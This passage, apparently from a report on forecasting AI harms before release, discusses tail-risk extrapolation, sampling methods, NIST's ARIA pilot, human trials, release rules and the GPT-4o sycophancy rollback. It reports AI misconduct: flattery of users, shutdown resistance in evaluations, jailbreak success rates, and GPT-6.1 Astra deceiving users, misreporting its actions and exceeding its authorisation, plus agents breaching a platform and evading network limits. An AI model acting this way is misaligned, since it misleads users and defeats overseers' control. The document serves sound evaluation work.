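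Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without drawing any samples. But harmful answers, such as advice to avoid one's friends, can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest probability in the test would not rise. This result is the most relevant to the companion chatbot, though the extrapolation was shorter.

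The method also worked fairly well on misaligned choices, such as resisting a shutdown, under different standing instructions. The model only had to pick one of two written options, so the result may not apply to open-ended tasks.

### The cost of measuring a small chance

Estimating p by sampling can cost more than the forecast saves. Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 conversations takes 10 million replies, and a conversation with a p of 0.0001 would produce only about one bad reply in its 10,000. For the same money, the developer could replay 10 million different conversations once each and extrapolate much less far. The method is worthwhile only if the developer can estimate p more cheaply, for instance by dropping conversations that clearly won't be among the ten with the highest p.

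Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers and weight each harmful one:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

As an invented example, suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original would give it once in 100,000. Each time that answer appears, it counts as 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0001 of a harmful answer. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates p for the original model.

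These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which the chatbot's developer has but an outside assessor may not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests and on models that don't reason before answering.

### When the line misleads

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when the distributions differ. They told a small model to keep a password secret and measured how likely various prompts were to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt and the later set contained the other types, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. The companion chatbot's developer would face a similar problem if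 it tested on conversations with students and then sold the chatbot to care homes.

Even a random sample of the relevant conversations can miss a rare and dangerous kind. In an invented example, 1 user in 50,000 has just left a close-knit religious community, and the chatbot is unusually likely to tell such users to cut off their relatives. A test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly include none of these users, but if the chatbot had a million users a day, about 20 of them would be in this group. The fitted line would then be based only on other users and would be too low, however carefully the developer drew it.

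With only ten points in the fit, chance also has a large effect on the forecast. In the invented table, if the measured value for the top 1 in 1,000 had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.02. If it had been 0.0005, the forecast would have been about 0.006. The developer can draw several test samples to see how much the forecast varies, and should report that range.

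Jones and colleagues also leave out users who adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Forecasts from first attempts will therefore be too low for a user who rephrases a question until she likes the answer. Repeating the same question also raises the chance of getting a bad reply. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing one, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

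### Tests on newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2025. The prompts were real user messages labeled toxic in the WildChat collection, and the risk was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

This result is serious for anyone who wants to use the method on real conversations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, but a model had written their misuse queries from a single set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than messages from thousands of users. The size of the error may be different for a leading commercial model, because an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm and the largest of the eleven models tested had 32 billion parameters. But the cause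 of the error could well remain, because real users will always include some rare kinds.

Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts of the worst case, but their test was easier. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both.

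Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training that changed the model very little cut it by a factor of 3.2.

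Such training could also make the score less meaningful, because a model might learn to reveal the password in a later part of its reply that the score doesn't cover. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. The companion chatbot's developer would need to check whole conversations in a similar way.

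### Oversampling risky cases

A developer can avoid extrapolating by testing more of the cases where it expects failures and correcting the estimate for that oversampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million random samples. They found that failures on maths problems cluster. For example, in one problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7.

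The researchers began with random samples of the values in a maths template, shifted the sampling step by step towards values that had caused failures, and weighted the results to recover the overall failure rate. For one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision. They kept some random sampling in the mix to avoid ignoring the remaining problems. This method is harder to apply to conversations, because a message from a lonely user doesn't come with a list of values to vary.

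*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those that cause the most extreme behaviour, vary them and repeat. They then multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage. In a made-up example where they keep the top 10% twice and 30% of the final set crosses the threshold for the rare behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

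Eshra and colleagues used this method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often the models produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a mathematical procedure assembles the prompts from fragments of text, so the prompts don't represent what users write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

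For real conversations, stratified sampling is simpler. The developer divides the conversations into groups, samples the risky group more heavily and weights each group's results by its true share of all conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this as future work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a version for online platform content that uses a risk score to choose which items to sample and a language model to label them.

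Suppose a classifier picks out the 1% of conversations in which a distressed user mentions a friend or relative. The developer replays 50,000 of these and 50,000 of the rest, and finds 40 cases of bad advice in the first group and none in the second. All these figures are invented. The estimated prevalence is

0.01 × (40 ÷ 50,000) + 0.99 × (0 ÷ 50,000) = 0.000008

or 8 cases a day. A random sample of 100,000 would have included only about 1,000 of the risky conversations, and probably one case of bad advice or none.

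The developer gains this precision but has weaker evidence about the other 99% of conversations. By the 3/N rule, finding no cases in 50,000 of them means there could still be up to about 59 a day, compared with 30 a day for a random sample of 100,000 with no cases. If the classifier overlooks a kind of risky conversation, the estimate of 8 could be far too low. Finding a single case in the second group would add about 20 a day to the estimate, so people should read any such case closely and look for others like it before the developer relies on the total.

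## From model behaviour to effects on people and institutions

The stratified sample gave an estimate of 8 cases of bad advice a day. How much harm this advice causes depends on what users do with it and how the people and institutions around them react.

### The chain from a reply to a harm

| Link | What the developer needs to find out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many different users get the bad advice, how often, and how vulnerable they are | Conversation records grouped by user |
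| Reliance | Whether users believe the advice and consider following it | Field tests, in which ordinary people use the chatbot much as they would at home |
| Response | Whether users stay at home when they would otherwise have gone out | A randomised trial with a comparison group |
| Displacement | Whether time with the chatbot replaces friends or television | Diaries or contact records kept over months, with a comparison group |
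| Feedback | How friends, clubs and services react, and whether this drives users further towards the chatbot | Interviews with friends; attendance, budgets and staffing over several years |

Replaying past conversations helps estimate only exposure, and it gives a rate per reply rather than per person. Eight bad replies could reach eight people once each or one person eight times.

In an invented example, the chatbot gives the bad advice to 100 users a day. Thirty of them stay at home, but 20 would have done so anyway, so the advice causes 10 missed evenings. A rival chatbot gives the advice half as often, to 50 users a day, but its users trust it more, and 25 of them stay at home who would otherwise have gone out. The rival therefore causes two and a half times as many missed evenings.

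The harm from displacement depends on what the chatbot replaces. If a user spends an hour with it each night instead of watching television, her friends may not notice, but if she gives up her phone call to her sister, her sister loses that conversation too.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In its evaluation plan, NIST extends the study from the model to "the combined system of models and people". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

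| Scenario | What the user wants | The risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without plot surprises | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A meal that fits a diet or budget | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | False statements made with confidence |

Harmless stand-ins let people test applications freely without handling dangerous material. But an application that keeps the end of *Friends* secret may still reveal a medical record, so someone would have to check whether applications that protect the stand-in also protect real records.

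NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed set of prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications for their own plans and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

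Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. In the pilot report (NIST, 2025), an application could break its rules by either releasing forbidden information or withholding permitted information. Counting withheld information as a violation would be useful for the companion chatbot, which could avoid all bad advice about friends by refusing to talk about them. When asked whether a rule had been broken, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and they couldn't tell 111 times.

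### How the Contextual Robustness Index works

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is meant to capture how well a system keeps working across the settings where people use it. The index is a measurement tree in which each score summarises the scores below it, so a reader can trace the overall result back to individual answers.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the calculation and apply it to three of the applications. They drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. The calculation has five steps:

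1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.
2. Combine all the answers to each question.
3. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators and another for the users.
4. Average those two scores to get a score for each level of testing. Model testing has only annotators.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For the Meal Planner application, the field testers' scores on five questions were 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67 and 3.33, with a median of 2.03. The annotators' score for the same level was 3.56, and averaging it with the median gives 2.80. Red teaming gave 3.39 and model testing 6.30, so the overall score is 6.30, the highest of the three.

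| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder (proprietary model) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers (open-source model) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner (fine-tuned open-source model) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest level is cautious, because good results elsewhere can't hide a problem. A plain average would have given the Meal Planner 4.16. But the rule also gives a lot of weight to the level with the worst result, which here came from a scenario with only eight scripted prompts.

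The overall score also depends on the choice of median or mean. Field testers gave the TV application scores of 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the application's overall score would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29, and that score would have come from red teaming. Greenberg and colleagues warn readers not to rank the applications because the index does not yet include a measure of uncertainty. The three applications also did different tasks.

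### What the pilot found

The levels gave conflicting results. The Meal Planner looked most worrying on the scripted prompts, yet field testers were fairly content with it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators saw, the application may have handled isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may have been unlike what people ask when they plan a meal. Which explanation is right matters, because users who missed a forbidden ingredient could be content with a meal plan that would harm them.

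The TV application had the opposite pattern, with its best result in model testing and its worst in field testing. Its field testers reported no spoilers, while annotators of the field tests gave it 3.26 out of 10 for broken rules. The annotators may have counted it as a broken rule when the application withheld permitted information. Someone who hasn't watched a series also has trouble recognising a spoiler. Users of the companion chatbot could have similar trouble, because a person who is slowly losing touch with her friends may not see the chatbot's advice as bad.

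Across the three applications, both users and annotators were more favourable than unfavourable. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules.

The pilot measured little of what happens between a model's reply and any resulting harm. Its questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the series or take the trip, but this item measured only intentions. The published index left it out, and the five questionnaire items it used for field testing were about the quality of the answers. NIST had planned for the index to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to its *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, but the pilot covered only validity and reliability. ARIA is also not designed for oversight or certification, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, so a low score is not an approval.

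In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a planning guide that outlines the components of evaluations like the one in the pilot report. A team assessing the companion chatbot could use the same three levels: scripted messages from a lonely user, red teamers who try to elicit the bad advice, and volunteers who talk to the chatbot about their own week. The team could also go further than the pilot by asking the volunteers a week later whether they had seen their friends.

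### A capable model and an inexperienced user

Tests of a model's knowledge can be a misleading guide to what people will manage to do with it. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, raising concern that they could help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this concern in a real laboratory.

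The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled a procedure with possible harmful uses. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know each participant's group.

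Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. The success rate on one core task was 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

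The trial also suggested where the models were less helpful. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but often made mistakes in a task that required choosing exact materials. In that task, participants with language models sent their first orders sooner but ordered the correct materials about as often as the other group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

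Asking participants whether language models help would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that the models had helped.

These results are reassuring only about novices using the models of mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and users have had another year of practice. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 but did not publish until February 2026. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the methodological problems of such trials. The emerging solutions they describe include standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new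 model comes out.

Guidance is also starting to appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines based on practice in fields such as medicine and economics. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for public comment. "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with what they could do before. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies must now use for AI in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

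### Four weeks of conversations with a chatbot

The effects that matter for the companion chatbot are on loneliness and contact with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, measured both in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In an experiment that produced more than 300,000 messages, they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

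The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. Participants talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the influence of history on technology.

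With time spent held constant, users of the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users (regression coefficient −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5) and slightly less lonely (−0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4). Someone who compared transcripts of the three versions might well have expected the engaging voice to make people most dependent. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier (+0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than those who chose their own topics. A developer who treated "talks about feelings" as a single risk would have missed this difference.

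The effects were small, and the advantages of voice faded among people who used it longer each day. The comparison also held time constant, although people with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. If the voice leads people to talk longer and longer use does harm, this comparison leaves out part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to add a voice would want the total difference between the groups, including the effects of any extra use.

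People who spent more time using the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it. Heavy use may have left less time for friends, or people who became lonely during the study, for example because a partner moved out, may have turned to the chatbot.

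The study also cannot show whether chatting is better or worse than not chatting, because every participant used a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly when averaged over all conditions, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The companion chatbot's developer would therefore need a group without the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one in its three-week experiment with the popular chatbot Replika. The developer would also have to recruit enough vulnerable people. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI study were moderately lonely, averaging 2.22 on the scale from 1 to 4, and most had never used a companion chatbot. If 2% of users are recently bereaved, the hypothetical share used earlier, a random sample of 981 would include about 20 of them, or about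 two in each of nine conditions.

Even a good trial can underestimate harm to relationships. Suppose two friends enrol and only one gets the chatbot. If she stops calling the other, both become lonelier. But the other friend is in the comparison group, so that friend's loneliness reduces the difference between the groups instead of counting as part of the harm.

### Language models that play users and populations

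Trials take months and can hurt participants, so an assessor might replace the people with language models. The assessor writes a profile, such as that of a 58-year-old widow who lives near her sister and sleeps badly, and tells a model to act as that person. In this role, the model talks to the companion chatbot for several simulated days. The assessor then asks it to decide, as the widow, whether to accept her sister's dinner invitation.

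To simulate a population, the assessor repeats this with thousands of profiles whose ages, incomes and living arrangements match those of the expected users. The simulated people can also affect each other. For example, a sister who gets no answer may stop calling. The assessor runs the simulation twice, with and without the chatbot, and compares the outcomes. Simulating two years might take an afternoon, and the assessor can compare the same person with and without the chatbot over the same period, which is impossible with real people.

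Only a comparison with human data can show whether the results are correct. Nubank's comparison, for example, showed that it could use simulated customers to distinguish the best version of its service agent from the worst, but not to predict how often each version would fail. The comparison covered only behaviour within a conversation, but the companion chatbot's developer wants to know what people do afterwards.

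The main objection to simulated people is that assessors mistake plausible behaviour for accurate behaviour. A language model can write a believable story in which a widow turns down dinner after a long talk with a chatbot, and another in which she goes. The assessor needs to know what share of real widows would do each, and can't learn that from the simulated conversations. People who rated pairs of stories about a transparency law likewise found two different endings almost equally plausible.

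Adding more simulated people doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose 30% of real users would follow the advice to stay at home, but the model behind the simulation tends to make people too obedient and puts the share at 40%. With 10,000 simulated users, the assessor would report 40% with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. That margin covers chance variation between simulated users but not the model's bias.

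Some human limits are also hard to imitate. A language model playing one of the laboratory novices would already know a good deal of biology. It also couldn't do the physical work, so it would have to guess how often a beginner's technique fails, which is what the trial set out to measure. Similarly, a simulated lonely user has no history, such as a bad night's sleep or tension with her sister, beyond what the profile contains.

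A stricter test would be to predict a trial's results before seeing them. An assessor could simulate the nine conditions of the chatbot experiment, using a model whose training ended before the results came out in March 2025, and compare the predicted differences between conditions with the measured ones. These differences matter more than each person's final score because participants' loneliness at the start very strongly predicted their loneliness at the end (coefficient 0.88). A simulation that merely copied everyone's first answer would therefore appear accurate while predicting no change.

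Until a simulation passes tests like this for the outcome being studied, researchers can best use it to prepare a trial. They can find confusing questions or experimental conditions that make no difference to the conversation, and fixing these before recruiting people saves money.

### When several systems and institutions interact

A trial usually examines one product at a time, but some harms come from combining parts that each work acceptably. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should study these combinations directly. They call it a cascade when one component's output changes what the next component does and the effects accumulate.

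One example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee having a stressful afternoon writes that he feels overwhelmed. The system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database, and an outside service analyses all of this and wrongly classifies it as a crisis. The system then draws up an intervention plan, and a language model writes a caring reply based on it. Meanwhile, the company files a formal report about him.

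A grader who read only the language model's reply might find nothing wrong with it. Suppose 10,000 employees each write one such message a month and the outside service wrongly classifies 2% of these messages as crises (invented figures). The company would file 200 unnecessary reports a month, even if none of the model's replies were bad.

Neumann and Singh also describe how responsibility spreads across a supply chain. The company that trained the model, the one that built the application and the one that runs the crisis service can usually see and control only their own parts. Testing the whole application shows that employees receive unwanted reports, but not which component caused them. Access to the model's internals doesn't solve this either, since the other components may remain hidden.

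Their example is hypothetical, and they don't estimate how common such cascades are. Still, a developer with access to every component can test for them before release. It can send a message through the full system, then send it again with one component at a time switched off or replaced. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, because ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Components that choose their own tools as they work would add many more. The developer can start with the combinations that trigger an action outside the chat, such as a report or a call to a relative.

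Interactions between institutions are harder to test. Suppose the companion chatbot's popularity leads to a 10% fall in calls to a town's helpline. The council responds by cutting its opening hours, and some callers who can't get through switch to the chatbot. If each lost call leads to cuts that drive away another half a call, the total fall is

10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%

The feedback has doubled the original effect. If each lost call led to 0.8 more lost calls, the total decline would be 50%, and with 1 or more, the decline would continue until the helpline closed. These figures are invented, and the developer cannot get the real ones from its tests, because they depend on how the council sets its budget and how callers react to a busy line.

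Several products can also have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. If one chatbot leads 3% of a choir's members to quit, the choir will survive, but ten such chatbots with different users could end it. Chatbots that rely on the same underlying model may share its faults, so a user who gets bad advice from one and switches to another may get the same advice. Each developer could therefore correctly find that its own product has a small effect, even when the combined effect is large.

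No current pre-release method measures how funders, clubs and rival companies will respond to a product, how those responses will affect each other, or how several companies' chatbots will affect a town over several years. Field tests and trials with individual volunteers leave the town's services largely unchanged. A trial that gave the chatbot to some whole towns and withheld it from others could detect local effects, but it would amount to releasing the product in the towns that received it. A simulation can include a council and a choir, but the assessor has to supply the rules for their reactions or rely on guesses generated by a language model. The developer can use such a simulation to identify which reactions would matter most, and then ask the council's budget officer how she would decide.

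## Deciding on release and checking the forecast afterwards

The developer of the companion chatbot now has an estimate of 8 cases of bad advice a day, weak evidence about how that advice affects people, and a launch date. To decide whether to launch, it needs a rule that it wrote before the results came in. A team that has already seen the estimate and wants to launch can easily persuade itself that anything below 10 was always acceptable.

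### Writing the rule in advance

Suppose the developer sets a limit of 10 cases a day beforehand (an invented figure, like the others for this chatbot). It also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Its estimate came from 40 cases in 50,000 risky conversations, so the true figure for that group could plausibly be about 6 to 11 a day. The other conversations, where it found no cases, could add as many as 59 more a day. The developer can release the chatbot if its rule is that the best estimate must be below 10, but not if it must be 95% confident of staying below 10. The second rule is safer, but the developer should check in advance that its test is large enough for a harmless chatbot to pass.

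The rule should also name someone who can stop the release without the launch team's agreement. OpenAI committed to safety baselines and a Safety Advisory Group in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on precautions against severe risks. If such a group only advises, the developer should record who makes the decision and that person's reasons for departing from any of the advice.

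| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence meets every condition | Any adult can sign up |
| Limited release | A small group of users can supply the missing evidence, and the possible harm is mild and reversible | A random 10% of existing users get the new version |
| Redesign | The developer knows the likely cause and can test a fix | The developer retrains the chatbot and repeats the replay |
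| Refusal | The possible harm is severe and no safeguard has proved reliable | The developer doesn't sell the chatbot to crisis services |

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities can be a reason to take precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes similar decisions in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

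OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet its critical threshold. According to Fortune (2026), this means the model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. The company first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A limited release that lasts only days can reveal common faults, but not rare ones or slow changes in users' lives.

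### Why a low rate is not enough for severe harms

Suppose the developer's only condition is that no harmful behaviour may occur in more than 1 in 100,000 conversations. The bad advice about friends occurs in 8 in a million, so it passes. Encouraging a suicidal user to act would also pass if it happened once in 10 million conversations. But with 1 million conversations a day, it would happen about 36 times a year, and some of those users might die.

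A stricter limit for the severe behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the developer couldn't show that the system meets it. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean replays. Multiplying each rate by a severity score doesn't help much either, since someone would have to decide how many minor harms, such as missed parties, are as bad as one death.

For severe harms, the conditions should also cover safeguards. The developer could require that the chatbot pass a test of several thousand crisis conversations written to make it fail, that a separate system detect users in danger, and that a person be able to switch off the feature within an hour. It could also decide in advance that one confirmed case of harm after release will lead to an investigation and a temporary withdrawal.

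Rates are even less reassuring when misuse is deliberate, because people can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but someone who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore combines refusals with safety classifiers and later detection of abuse.

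### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this behaviour.

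Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, had given generally good results, including on behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small number of people who tried the update had also seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against users' approval, and it launched the update.

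Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its human testers. I agree, because people often like flattery, so users' approval in an A/B test couldn't show that the model wasn't flattering them. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to judge it. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The developer of a companion chatbot could make the same mistake, since a user who dreads a party may give a thumbs-up to advice to stay at home.

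OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It could react quickly partly because the behaviour was widespread. Two days of user feedback would probably not reveal a fault that occurred in 8 of every million conversations.

OpenAI had previously used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the rollback, it promised to:

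- treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes offer an early version to volunteers first;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

When testers have a vague worry about a model, a practical rule is to require the team to write a specific test for it before launch. In this case, a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea might have been enough. The case doesn't justify letting testers veto any model that feels wrong, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

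### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is the main public source for the reasons. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions.

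Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. But it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop trying when a task becomes difficult. The two changes may be related, because a model that has learned to keep going when a task is difficult may also keep going when it lacks permission. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

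Outsiders can't check much of this. GPT-6.1 Astra performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the original report did not identify them. The press accounts also contain no scores, no pass mark and no indication of whether OpenAI set one beforehand. OpenAI did report that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases when tested on difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this was one of the two evaluations, a rate of either 1% or 40% for GPT-6.1 Astra would count as worse.

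OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference, which is some evidence that the problem was real. The decision also fits the company's promise in 2025 to let deception block a release. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Its agents had breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some work on its most capable models after another agent got around network restrictions. We can't infer from this one decision that OpenAI would apply the same standard under less pressure.

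The result was closer to a redesign than a permanent refusal to release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Scoring a forecast

After release, the developer can check its forecast only if it recorded the forecast beforehand and keeps the measurement fixed. It should give someone outside the company a dated copy of every forecast, so that it can't later publish only the successful ones. If it has to improve the grader, it should run the old and new graders on the same conversations.

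A forecast also needs a naive baseline for comparison, meaning a prediction that takes almost no work. For a rate, the baseline can be the previous model's rate. OpenAI's preregistered replay forecasts were no more accurate overall than this baseline. For a yes-or-no event, the baseline can be how often the event followed earlier releases.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probabilities for yes-or-no events:

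Brier score = (p − o)²

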